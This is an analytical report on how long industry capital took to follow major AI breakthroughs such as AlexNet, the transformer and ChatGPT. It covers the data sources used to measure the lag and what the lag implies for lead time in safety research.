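# How long industry capital took to follow major AI breakthroughs, and what that implies for safety work

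## What are the four breakthroughs, and what does it mean for capital to follow one?

The capital lag of an artificial intelligence (AI) method is the time between the first public result in which it clearly beat existing methods and the first commitment of at least $1 billion whose purpose depends on it. This report measures the lag for four breakthroughs. The first is convolutional networks, which recognise images. The second is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The third is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, together with the chat assistant, the product that brought such models to the public. The fourth is the reasoning models of 2024, which work through problems in steps. Capital was already in place when they arrived, so they provide a test of any pattern in the earlier cases.

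The lag matters for AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Until someone pays to scale up a method that works in the laboratory, it exists mostly in small versions, and researchers can look for its failures while those failures do little damage. If money takes five years to arrive, they have about five years to do this. If it takes five months, they will do much of their work on systems that customers already rely on. But a method that lacks funding also tends to have few people working on it. Evans (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, notes that the approach now dominant in AI spent decades as a minority programme that an earlier consensus had largely discarded. Hardly anyone had a reason to use those decades for safety work.

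Economic history gives some reason to expect a delay. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) describes a breakthrough as "only the first step in the long process of innovation" and cites the Solow paradox, named for the economist Robert Solow, who remarked in the late 1980s that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The usual explanation is that firms needed years to rebuild their processes and infrastructure around computers. But that delay is between a technology and its economic effects, and investors need not wait for those effects. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at $581.69 billion for 2025, while describing the evidence for economy-wide productivity gains as still "early and mixed".

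### The four methods

All four breakthroughs rely on neural networks. A neural network is a large collection of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the answer on. The units are arranged in layers, so that pixel values go in at one end and, say, the label "cat" comes out at the other. Training sets the weights, usually starting from random values. A program feeds in an example, measures the error of the output as a single number E, and works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight w would alter E. This backward calculation is called backpropagation. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, w ← w − ε·∂E/∂w, where ε is a small step size, and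 moves on to the next example. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) find it very surprising that such a simple approach works so well, given large training sets, many layers and huge amounts of computation. Capital matters here because it can buy more computation.

A convolutional network is a neural network with some knowledge of images built in. In an ordinary network, a unit that has learned to detect a pen stroke in the top left corner doesn't help detect the same stroke in the bottom right. A convolutional network uses small detectors that each process one patch of the image at a time, with the same weights at every position. It also learns its features from the pixels. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) explains that before convolutional networks, engineers usually designed features by hand and had to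 start again for each new problem.

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. It processes sequences, such as the words of a sentence, using an operation called attention. For each position, the network computes a list of numbers, the query, and compares it with a similar list, the key, at every other position by taking their scalar product. It converts these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, then outputs the weighted average of a third set of lists, the values. In translation, for example, this lets the network use the relevant words wherever they appear in the original sentence. Transformers also suit a kind of training that needs no human labels, in which the program hides words in a text and the network predicts them. By 2021, transformers were in routine industrial use, according to Bengio, LeCun and Hinton.

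A model trained only to predict text will continue a question as readily as answer it. RLHF adds another round of training to deal with this. People compare outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score r that agrees with those choices; in the standard version, the probability that people prefer output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to push the language model towards outputs with high scores. The comparisons stand in for a formula for a good answer, which nobody knows how to write. The practice continues: Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's published account of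 how it trained and tested a model.)

Of the four breakthroughs, chat assistants added the least new technique. A developer takes a large pretrained transformer, trains it further to behave as an assistant, and lets anyone converse with it through a text box. The defining example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Its novelty was public access, which also gave OpenAI data from users. In *GPT-4* (2023), its announcement of a later model, OpenAI reported training on feedback that ChatGPT users had submitted. It is debatable whether chat assistants are a breakthrough in the same sense as the others, since ChatGPT mostly demonstrated demand rather than the kind of accuracy a convolutional network had shown. Investors may have been waiting for evidence of that demand.

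### From idea to mass use

A method starts as an idea, as when Kunihiko Fukushima proposed the neocognitron, a forerunner of the convolutional network, in 1979. The second stage is the demonstration, the first public result in which the method clearly beats existing ones. First money is the first purchase, grant or funding round that is plainly a response to that demonstration. Large-scale investment begins with the first commitment of at least $1 billion whose purpose depends on the method. The next stage is building, which means ordering the chips, putting up the data centres and connecting the power. The last is deployment, which means use by large numbers of people or firms.

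Five intervals follow from these stages.

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Lag to first money | the demonstration becomes public | someone first pays in response to it |
| Capital lag | the demonstration becomes public | someone commits at least $1 billion |
| Build time | a company commits the money | the chips and data centres are running |
| Private interval | a developer knows of a result | outsiders know of it too |
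| Lead time | safety researchers can study the method | systems built on it are in large-scale use |

Build time is easy to overlook because announcements make the news more often than construction does. In September 2025, OpenAI signed a $300 billion, five-year contract with the cloud company Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity. The contract begins in 2027, at least fifteen months after it was signed.

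The $1 billion threshold is arbitrary, and it has become much easier to reach. By Stanford HAI's figures, $1 billion was about 7% of all corporate investment in AI in 2013 and less than 0.2% in 2025, when 28 private funding events exceeded that amount. A fixed threshold can therefore make recent lags look short even if investors recognise good methods no faster than before. The lag to first money avoids this distortion because it has no threshold.

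In the simplest case, researchers start work on the day of the demonstration and large-scale use has to wait for new data centres, so lead time is capital lag plus build time. A capital lag of four years and a build time of eighteen months would then give safety researchers five and a half years. In practice, a developer that already has chips, or can rent them, need not wait for construction. Researchers may also read about a method long before they can afford to train anything with it, in which case their lead time starts later.

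A further complication is that developers have a model before the public does. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a commentary on European Union law, that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Anthropic gave its staff a first early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026 and published the system card six weeks later, on April 7. Even then, it released the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Both figures probably underestimate the full interval, because they start when staff could use the model, and a developer usually learns something about it earlier. Anthropic writes that early indications during training had worried it enough to hold a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use the model widely.

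The private interval gives a lab's own staff lead time on safety work but delays most researchers elsewhere. OpenAI says it spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned. It also let some outside experts test the model before release, but most others had to wait.

The interval may also never end, since, as Pistillo notes, a company can keep a model for internal use throughout its life. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions (2026)*, interviewers asked researchers what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected laboratories to keep such models internal and only 20% expected public deployment. One participant described a likely compromise in which a company keeps its full model and sells cheaper ones trained on the full model's outputs. Participants also named pressures toward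 release, including the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting. The sample is small, and these expectations may be wrong. But if the half who expected internal use are right, the capital lag as outsiders measure it could reach zero or turn negative, because a company that trusts its own unpublished result can commit billions before any public demonstration.

Regulators have begun to ask for some of this information. California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, requires quarterly summaries of how a developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice asks for a description of how the developer has used a model. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object that neither specifies which facts about internal deployment a developer must give. They propose, among other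 things, that developers report how internal models differ in ability from public ones and what share of internal computing goes to the internal models. They also acknowledge that news of one company shifting computing power towards internal research could push its rivals to do the same. Disclosure would then shorten the lag it helps outsiders to see.

### When the clock starts

Convolutional networks show how much the measured delay depends on the choice of start date. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported a 1% error rate on zip code digits from the US Postal Service, with the system rejecting about 9% of the digits as too uncertain to classify. By 1998 NCR, a maker of banking equipment, was selling a cheque reader built around a convolutional network. LeCun and colleagues give its volume as several million cheques a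 day in their abstract but millions a month in their introduction, so the scale of use is uncertain. In 2012 a convolutional network won the ImageNet contest in recognising objects in photographs, almost halving the error rate. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call the winner "basically" the kind of network that LeCun's group had been developing for many years.

Counting from 1989 instead of 2012 adds 23 years to the lag, and counting from 1998 adds 14, whatever date after 2012 is used for the first billion-dollar commitment. An earlier date is defensible because LeCun and colleagues found in their 1998 comparison that convolutional networks outperformed every other technique they tested on handwritten digits, which clearly meets the definition of a demonstration. The case for 2012 is that digits are a narrow problem, and success on them left open whether the method would work on ordinary photographs.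 The 2012 winner was also much larger, with 60 million adjustable weights compared with fewer than 10,000 in the group's 1989 networks. It was trained on more than a million labelled images with graphics chips, and no plausible investment could have produced the same result in 1990.

Therefore, 2012 seems the better starting point for measuring how fast capital reacts, but it is less obviously right for measuring lead time. Anyone who wanted to study how convolutional networks fail could have started in 1989, though they would have needed unusual foresight to choose that method from the many available.

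It can also be unclear which breakthrough an investment followed, which makes the date less certain. In 2009 two graduate students using Nvidia graphics chips showed that deep neural networks could slightly beat the best existing systems on a standard speech test, and by 2012 Google was using a production version to improve voice search on Android phones. A company that put money into neural networks in 2013 may have been responding to the speech results as much as to ImageNet.

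### Four kinds of capital, and who can see them

Venture funding, in which investors buy stakes in young private companies, is fairly visible. Using a commercial database, Stanford HAI counts 5,505 private investment events in AI in 2025, including private equity as well as venture capital. The size was undisclosed in 324 of them, about 6%. But the database covers only companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013. It therefore omits everything from the months just after the 2012 ImageNet contest. It also omits small early investments in companies that never raised more, and the first money to follow a breakthrough is often of this kind.

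Acquisitions usually become public, though their prices do not always, and it can be unclear what counts as one. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from the coding startup Windsurf and agreed to pay $2.4 billion in licence fees for some of its technology, but did not buy the company. A strict count of acquisitions would exclude this deal, even though it moved people and technology much as a purchase would.

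A large company's response to a new method is likely to begin in its internal research budget, the part of its spending that outsiders see least. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. An observer who added up the training costs of the released models would therefore have missed about nine-tenths of the spending. Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, took the $5 billion total from press reports.

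Better figures tend to come when a company sells shares to the public. Denain and Wu could repeat the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both had published their research computing costs before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs accounted for about 23% and 12% of those costs, respectively. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a public offering, on October 26, 2026. The figure of $8.945 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year comes from that filing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported it the same day. This kind of disclosure comes late; Anthropic had been developing models for years before it filed.

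Capital expenditure is company spending on long-lived assets, in this case mostly chips, data centres and power. Listed companies have to publish the total, but its purpose is harder to establish because the same chips can train an image recogniser or a language model, or run an advertising system. The purpose is clearer in project announcements, but the amounts are less certain. For example, when OpenAI, the investment group SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced the Stargate data centre project in January 2025, they planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029.

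These four sources also overlap. OpenAI owned little computing hardware in 2024 and rented what it used, so the same dollar could appear as venture funding, as part of OpenAI's research budget, and as capital expenditure when the cloud provider bought chips to meet the demand. Adding the sources together would count that dollar three times. Measuring a lag avoids this problem because it needs only the date of the earliest qualifying commitment from any one source.

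## What can funding, compute and hiring data show?

The best-known annual total for AI investment, from Stanford HAI's AI Index, was $14.57 billion in 2013 and about forty times that in 2025. Looking for the year in which this total jumps is a poor way to measure a capital lag, partly because of how the data firm Quid compiles it and partly because of the arithmetic of any fast-growing series. Records of computing power and job advertisements have different gaps.

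### How Quid counts AI investment

Quid searches the profiles of more than 8 million companies, drawing on the commercial databases Capital IQ and Crunchbase. It looks for the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" and "deep learning" in companies' business descriptions and websites, according to Stanford HAI's methods appendix. It then adds up four kinds of deal for the matching companies: private investment, in which a company sells new shares or debt to chosen investors; purchases of less than half of a company's existing shares; mergers and acquisitions; and public offerings.

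None of the search terms names a method, so nobody can split the total between methods such as convolutional networks and transformers. The terms also include companies with only a loose connection to AI. For example, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) lists GAC Aion, a Chinese electric car maker, as the largest private investment of 2022, at $2.54 billion. The second-largest acquisition was the $17.18 billion purchase of Citrix, a software company listed under data management and human-resources technology.

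The omissions are larger. According to Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), which republishes the series, the data exclude companies' internal research, capital expenditure and all public funding. Google could have spent a billion dollars on internal neural network research in 2013 without changing the total. Public money matters most in China, where state-run investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion of private investment that Quid has counted in China since 2013.

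Quid also keeps adding companies to its database, which changes the figures for past years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) gave the total for 2020 as $67.9 billion. That total rose to $146.74 billion in the 2023 edition and is now $221.87 billion. Some of the increase may come from companies that only later began to describe themselves as AI companies, since Quid updates its company profiles every week. Comparisons between years should therefore use figures from the same edition.

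### Testing a simple rule

Suppose that capital has followed a breakthrough in the first year when the total is at least double its starting level. By that measure, the lag was three years for each of three breakthroughs. The series begins in 2013, so the lag for the 2012 ImageNet result has to be measured from that year. The total first passed double its 2013 level, or $29.14 billion, in 2016. The transformer appeared in 2017, when the total was $53.72 billion, and the total first passed double that, $107.44 billion, in 2020. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and the total reached double that year's level, $506.5 billion, in 2025.

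This looks like a discovery until one applies the rule to every other year.

| Starting year | Total ($ billion) | First year at double | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.57 | 2016 | 3 |
| 2014 | 19.04 | 2017 | 3 |
| 2015 | 25.43 | 2017 | 2 |
| 2016 | 33.82 | 2018 | 2 |
| 2017 | 53.72 | 2020 | 3 |
| 2018 | 79.62 | 2020 | 2 |
| 2019 | 103.27 | 2020 | 1 |
| 2020 | 221.87 | 2025 | 5 |
| 2021 | 360.73 | not by 2025 | – |
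| 2022 | 253.25 | 2025 | 3 |
| 2023 | 201.00 | 2025 | 2 |
| 2024 | 253.02 | 2025 | 1 |
| 2025 | 581.69 | – | – |

For years with none of the four breakthroughs, the time the total took to double ranges from one year (2019) to five (2020), and the 2021 total has yet to double. The 2014 total took three years, the same as the totals for the breakthrough years. The total for 2024, when reasoning models first appeared, took one year.

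The rule would also give about three years if breakthroughs had no effect at all. A fortyfold rise over twelve years is an average growth rate of about 36% a year. A series growing steadily at that rate would be 1.85 times its starting level after two years and 2.51 times after three, so the rule would give three years from any starting point.

The real series is much less smooth. Seven of the eleven doublings in the table fall in 2020 or 2025, so the rule mostly measures the time until whichever of those years comes next. In its 2021 edition, Stanford HAI attributed the growth in 2020 largely to mergers, as industries consolidated and the pandemic hurt small businesses. Its examples included Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which makes networking equipment, and the consulting firm Capgemini's purchase of Altran, an engineering consultancy. Neither purchase is easily explained as a delayed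 reaction to a 2017 paper on translation.

Small changes in the data also change the lags. The 2019 total fell 4% short of double the 2017 level; had it been slightly higher, the transformer's lag would have been two years. With the totals from the 2023 edition, the lag from 2018 is three years instead of two, and the lag from 2019 is two instead of one. The total therefore can't show a response to a particular method.

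### The fall in 2023

The total is hard to use as a measure of how investors responded to ChatGPT, because taken literally it would suggest that the release discouraged them for two years. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022, so 2023 was the first full year in which investors could react. The total fell by 21% that year and only returned to its 2022 level in 2024.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) shows that mergers and acquisitions fell by 31.2%, from $117.16 billion to $80.61 billion. This made up four-fifths of the overall decline as measured at the time. Private investment fell by only 7.2%, and the number of newly funded AI companies rose by 40.6%.

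A few transactions can explain much of this. The two largest acquisitions of 2022 in the AI Index list were Citrix and Nuance, a speech-recognition company bought for $19.8 billion. Together they cost $36.98 billion, slightly more than the $36.55 billion by which mergers fell the next year. Assuming the 2024 edition still counts both deals, removing them would leave the merger figure almost unchanged between 2022 and 2023. This isn't a fair correction, because 2023 had large deals of its own, but two software acquisitions can evidently account for a fifth of the world total.

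Interest rates also rose, with the US Federal Reserve raising its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023. An investor who could earn a return r elsewhere values a dollar of profit due in n years at 1/(1+r)^n dollars today. For a profit ten years away, raising r from 1% to 5% cuts that value by about a third, from 91 cents to 61 cents. Startups tend to lose more from this than established firms, since most of their profits lie far in the future. An AI company could therefore become much harder to fund in 2023 even if its technology had improved.

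### Records of models and chips

Epoch AI keeps a database of 3,731 AI models. Almost all have a publication date, which makes the database useful for finding when a method was demonstrated and when developers began to use it at scale. The database has much less information about spending. It includes estimates of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) for 38% of the models, and estimates of training cost for only 6%.

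Compute figures are often reconstructed from other data. One method multiplies the speed of the chips by the hours they ran and by the fraction of that speed the training actually achieved. Another estimates the number of operations, which for a language model is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, has 70 billion weights and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The chip method gives 7.7 × 10²³. This 9% difference is small compared with the growth in training compute for the largest models, which has been severalfold each year. But Llama 2 is among the best-documented models, and most estimates are based on less information.

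Coverage also varies over time. Epoch AI rates its records as most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, fair for 2010 to 2018, and "quite sparse" before 2010. It lists 152 vision models from the middle period, which includes the ImageNet breakthrough, and 536 since. Because the older records are less complete, a count of models per year would overstate the field's growth.

Counting the models that Epoch AI marks as notable can also be circular, because funding affects which models qualify. One way to qualify is a training cost above $1 million, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is greater, so heavy investment in a method makes more of its models notable for that reason alone. Every entry also needs reliable documentation, so a model that a company keeps to itself may never appear.

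Epoch AI has to estimate chip sales from company accounts. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it divides quarterly revenue from AI computing among chip types using the company's comments to investors, then divides each part by an estimated price. A rough calculation for the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip after ChatGPT, starts with the $38.9 billion Nvidia earned from AI computing in the year to January 2024. If about 80% of that came from H100s at $27,000 to $35,000 each, Nvidia sold between 0.9 and 1.2 million of them. To check the full model, its estimates can be compared with Nvidia's own figures. Nvidia reported selling 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China by October 2025 and 3 million of the next generation, while Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million.

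That is accurate enough to show a change in trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It connects the surge with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The timing fits, but the size of the response is uncertain for two reasons. Epoch AI's Nvidia estimates start in 2022, so they include less than a year of sales before ChatGPT, which is too little to establish the earlier trend. Nvidia had also begun shipping the H100 by October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so some of the growth in 2023 would probably have happened anyway as buyers moved to a better chip.

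Chip sales also lag behind decisions to buy. H100s were reportedly in widespread shortage in 2023, and sales during a shortage are limited by what factories can make, so some of the money buyers committed that year appears only in later sales. Data centres take even longer, with Epoch AI estimating about two years to build the largest. Records of computing capacity are therefore better for dating the end of a build-out than the decision to fund it.

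### Job advertisements

The company Lightcast collects job advertisements from more than 51,000 websites, removes duplicates and searches the text for skills. An advertisement counts as an AI job if it mentions any of over 300 skills on Lightcast's list. Lightcast's US records begin in 2010, two years before the ImageNet result, which gives them an advantage over the investment series for dating the earliest breakthrough.

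Hiring data can also be tied more closely to a particular method. The list of skills has separate entries for "Transformer (Machine Learning Model)", "Attention Mechanisms", "Reinforcement Learning", "AI Safety" and "AI Alignment". A researcher could in principle plot each one by year, but the AI Index publishes mostly broad groups such as machine learning, which appeared in 0.1% of US job advertisements in 2013 and 0.5% in 2020. That rise is too gradual to point to any one event.

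The list changes, though. Lightcast added 24 skills for the 2026 edition and created a group for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The group combines new terms such as "Agentic AI" with older ones such as "Chatbot", "Amazon Alexa" and "Interactive Kiosk". A term can also become less common while the technology spreads. The share of AI job advertisements that mentioned ChatGPT fell between 2024 and 2025, although few people would say that companies were losing interest in language models.

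Job advertisements show what employers want, but the people who matter most in the first months after a breakthrough may be hired without one. Google, for example, didn't have to advertise to get Windsurf's key staff. LinkedIn has a measure closer to actual hiring, based on members with AI skills who add a new employer to their profiles. But it compares each month with the average for 2016, so it can't show how hiring responded to the ImageNet breakthrough of 2012.

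Hiring and funding can also move in opposite directions. AI job postings in the United States fell from 325,724 in 2019 to 300,999 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Worldwide AI investment more than doubled over the same period, according to the current edition of the AI Index.

### Tying money to a method

The alternative is to start from individual commitments. A purchase agreement, funding announcement or securities filing usually gives a date, often gives a sum, and sometimes states what the money is for. If that purpose depends on the new method, the date shows directly when industry responded, whatever the rest of the market was doing. Finding these commitments takes judgement, and the search favours methods that succeeded, because few people look for the first investment in an idea that failed.

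Interest rates affect what such a date means, though they don't make it wrong. When money is cheap, investors may pay sooner for the same evidence, or pay before there is any. Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion in July 2025 in its seed round, normally a startup's first and smallest, and investors were largely betting on its people. When money is expensive, even investors fully convinced by a demonstration may wait. A short lag in one period and a long one in another may therefore reflect the cost of capital as much as how persuasive the results were.

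A single huge deal is a more direct problem here, because it can by itself set the date when industry capital appears to have followed a breakthrough. One unusually confident buyer can therefore make a whole industry look quick. Checking whether comparable commitments followed within a year or so helps guard against this.

A second kind of evidence is the method's share of total spending in some wider category. If higher interest rates cut spending on the method and on the whole category by a fifth, the share stays the same. Measured this way, the AI Index does show a response to ChatGPT, because private funding for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) grew almost ninefold in 2023 while total AI investment fell. Using shares doesn't fully remove the effect of interest rates, since higher rates reduce spending more on a method whose profits are further off than those of the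 rest of its category.

Shares of funding are very sensitive to large deals. CB Insights' *AIming high* (2026) counts $226 billion of funding for private AI companies in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The three largest rounds by model developers made up $160 billion of that, or 71%. Without OpenAI's $122 billion round, the other two would make up 37% of the remainder. A large deal elsewhere can also lower a method's share without changing its funding. If a method receives $10 billion out of $100 billion, and someone then invests $40 billion in an unrelated company in the same category, the method's share drops from 10% to 7%. Counting deals as well as dollars partly guards against these distortions.

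The choice of database can matter just as much. CB Insights counts $217 billion for private AI companies in 2025, whereas Quid counts $344.66 billion of private investment. Sources can also classify the same deal differently. CB Insights calls OpenAI's round a corporate minority investment, while law firm Ropes & Gray's *AI Quarterly Report Q1 2026* (2026) treats it as venture capital and names it as the main reason venture funding rose 613% in a year. M and T should therefore always come from the same source.

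The third approach is to look for a break in trend and compare it with the trend in a group that the breakthrough should not have affected. If money for the method goes from M₀ to M₁ while money for the comparison group goes from C₀ to C₁, the estimated effect is (M₁/M₀) ÷ (C₁/C₀). For example, if funding for the method triples while funding for other software startups rises by half, the method has twice the funding that general conditions would explain. The estimate is fair only if the two groups were growing at similar rates beforehand and respond similarly to interest rates. Established, profitable software firms would be a poor comparison for AI startups in 2023, because higher interest rates hurt them less.

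The breakthrough must also not affect the comparison group, which is difficult to ensure when both groups draw on the same investors. For example, a method might receive $10 billion and its comparison group $50 billion, before investors move $10 billion from the comparison group to the method. Money for the method has doubled, but the formula gives 2 ÷ 0.8, or 2.5, because it counts the shift once as a gain and again as a loss. One giant transaction in either group can also distort the result. Ropes & Gray report that the value of mergers in the first quarter of 2026 was up 2,486% on a year earlier, mainly because of a single $250 billion deal involving SpaceX, so a comparison based on that quarter's merger values would mean little.

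Identifying a break in trend also requires data from before the breakthrough, which limits the breakthroughs this method can cover. For ImageNet, only the job advertisement data start early enough, and they start just two years before it. For the transformer, there are four earlier years of investment totals but no earlier chip estimates. For ChatGPT, there are nine earlier years of investment data, but the Nvidia chip estimates start only in the year of its release. Lag measurements for older breakthroughs therefore have to rely more on individual dated commitments.

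## How quickly did money follow convolutional networks after 2012?

The Chinese internet company Baidu tried to hire the people behind the 2012 ImageNet result within days of their paper, and two months after the contest Google had agreed to buy their company. Billion-dollar commitments, mostly to cars, took much longer. The capital lag is between three and almost four and a half years, depending on how clearly spending must rely on convolutional networks to count.

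### What AlexNet did

The ImageNet contest asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, many as specific as a breed of dog. A program made five guesses for each photograph, and the judges counted an error if none was right. AlexNet, the winning entry in 2012, had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, built it with his graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Their entry averaged the answers of seven networks, but a single network had an error rate of about 18%, so averaging accounts for only about a quarter of the lead.

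Training AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics cards designed for video games. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained it and found that it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images. By 2019 newer designs could match its accuracy with 44 times less computation. Many university groups could therefore afford to repeat the experiment, or to look for the method's failures, such as adversarial examples (images with small changes that fool a network). Large companies could easily afford it, but they lacked people who knew how to make such a network learn.

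Neural networks had won vision contests before AlexNet. In USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber, who directed the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, said that his group's methods had won nine international competitions in visual recognition since 2009, in some cases outperforming people. USI, one of the laboratory's parent universities, had reason to promote it. But Andrew Ng, who worked at Stanford and Google, said in the same article that the group's use of graphics chips had substantially influenced his research.

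Measuring from 2009 would lengthen the lag to first money from two months to more than three years. But the earlier wins, some on problems as narrow as recognizing traffic signs, drew far less bidding than AlexNet did. An internet company storing billions of people's photographs could see an immediate use for the ImageNet result.

### An auction for three people

According to *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021), Kai Yu, a Baidu researcher who already knew Hinton, introduced him to a Baidu vice president, who offered $12 million to hire Hinton and his students for a few years. Baidu's American rivals were calling him too. Hinton reasoned that these companies would pay far more to acquire a business than to hire a few academics. With Baidu's agreement, he sought other offers and founded DNNresearch, which had three employees, no products and no plans to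 make any.

Hinton held the auction in December 2012 at Lake Tahoe, during the annual AI conference then known as NIPS. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a two-year-old London startup. They bid by email. After each bid, the others had an hour, later cut to half an hour, to raise the price by at least $1 million. DeepMind, which was offering its own shares instead of cash, soon dropped out. Microsoft left for good at about $22 million. Google and Baidu continued to $44 million, when Hinton stopped the auction and chose Google.

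The team was probably worth more to the bidders than the final price, since Hinton stopped the auction while they were still bidding. He cared more about where the three of them would work, and Google's representatives thought he was joking when he told them he was stopping. Even so, $44 million was almost four times Baidu's first offer and nearly $15 million a person. The money did not buy exclusive use of the method, which anyone could read about in the team's nine-page paper.

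Google announced the purchase on March 13, 2013, without giving a price. *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013), an AFP report, described DNNresearch as a specialist in getting machines to understand what people mean, and suggested that Google wanted better search by voice and by picture. Google was already using deep neural networks for voice search, so it may have wanted the team partly for speech. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, writes that Google bought the company in part for its advance in image recognition. The offers also began soon after the ImageNet paper, which suggests that ImageNet was the trigger.

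Google could offer Hinton larger models as well as money. Peter Norvig, then a director of research there, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

### Facebook's laboratory and DeepMind

Facebook formed an AI working group in September 2013 and announced a full laboratory on December 9, with teams in New York, London and California. AFP reported in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013) that Yann LeCun would direct it. LeCun had developed convolutional networks at Bell Laboratories, so his appointment closely connects the laboratory with them. Facebook announced no budget, so the announcement shows when it responded but not how large the response was.

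Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, fifteen months after the ImageNet result, for an undisclosed price. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cited reports of $400 million to $500 million, and USI put the price at around $500 million. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, gives $650 million. Even the lowest figure is nine times the price of DNNresearch, although the reviewer remarks that DeepMind had done nothing of note by then.

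DeepMind had built a program that learned to play Atari video games, using a convolutional network to process the screen and reinforcement learning to choose the moves. But its stated aim was general-purpose learning, and four of its early members, including the co-founder Shane Legg, had come from Schmidhuber's group. So when Google bought DeepMind, it was betting on neural networks in general, including their use in vision. Facebook had also wanted to buy the company, according to USI.

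All the reported prices are below $1 billion, but the purchase might pass a threshold that grew with the market. By the AI Index's totals, $500 million was about 2.6% of worldwide corporate investment in AI in 2014, and the same share in 2025 would be about $15 billion. If that is large enough to count, the capital lag was fifteen months.

### The first billion dollars

The earliest candidate above the fixed threshold is the Toyota Research Institute. On November 6, 2015, Toyota announced an initial investment of $1 billion over five years in this new company, which would have about 200 employees (Toyota, 2015). Two months earlier, it had promised $50 million over five years for joint research centres at MIT and Stanford (Toyota, *Remarks by TMC Senior Managing Officer Kiyotaka Ise at the Press Conference*, 2015).

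The amount Toyota committed is clear, but its link to convolutional networks is weak. The announcement mentions artificial intelligence, robotics and big data, but not machine vision or neural networks. The institute's head, Gill Pratt, was a roboticist who had run a disaster-robot contest for DARPA, the US defence research agency, and one of the institute's aims was to help older people indoors. Still, a car has to recognise what is in front of it to avoid crashes, so Toyota probably had the recent progress in vision in mind.

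General Motors agreed to buy Cruise Automation, a self-driving car startup, in March 2016, but the price is in doubt. Self-driving cars depend much more directly on recognising objects. Fortune reported a price of just over $1 billion, but in July GM's finance chief, Chuck Stevens, said the company had paid only $581 million in cash and stock. Primack (2016), in *More on What GM Paid To Buy Cruise Automation*, attributed the gap to GM's very narrow way of describing the deal's value. On GM's own figure, the purchase falls well short of the threshold.

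Intel's purchase of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, was far above it. In March 2017 Intel (2017) agreed to pay about $15.3 billion for what it called a leader in computer vision and machine learning. When the purchase closed in August, Intel described Mobileye's vision expertise as the "eyes" that would complement its own computing. This is the clearest of the three cases, but Mobileye was founded in 1999 and was selling camera systems to car makers before AlexNet, so Intel was also paying for an established business.

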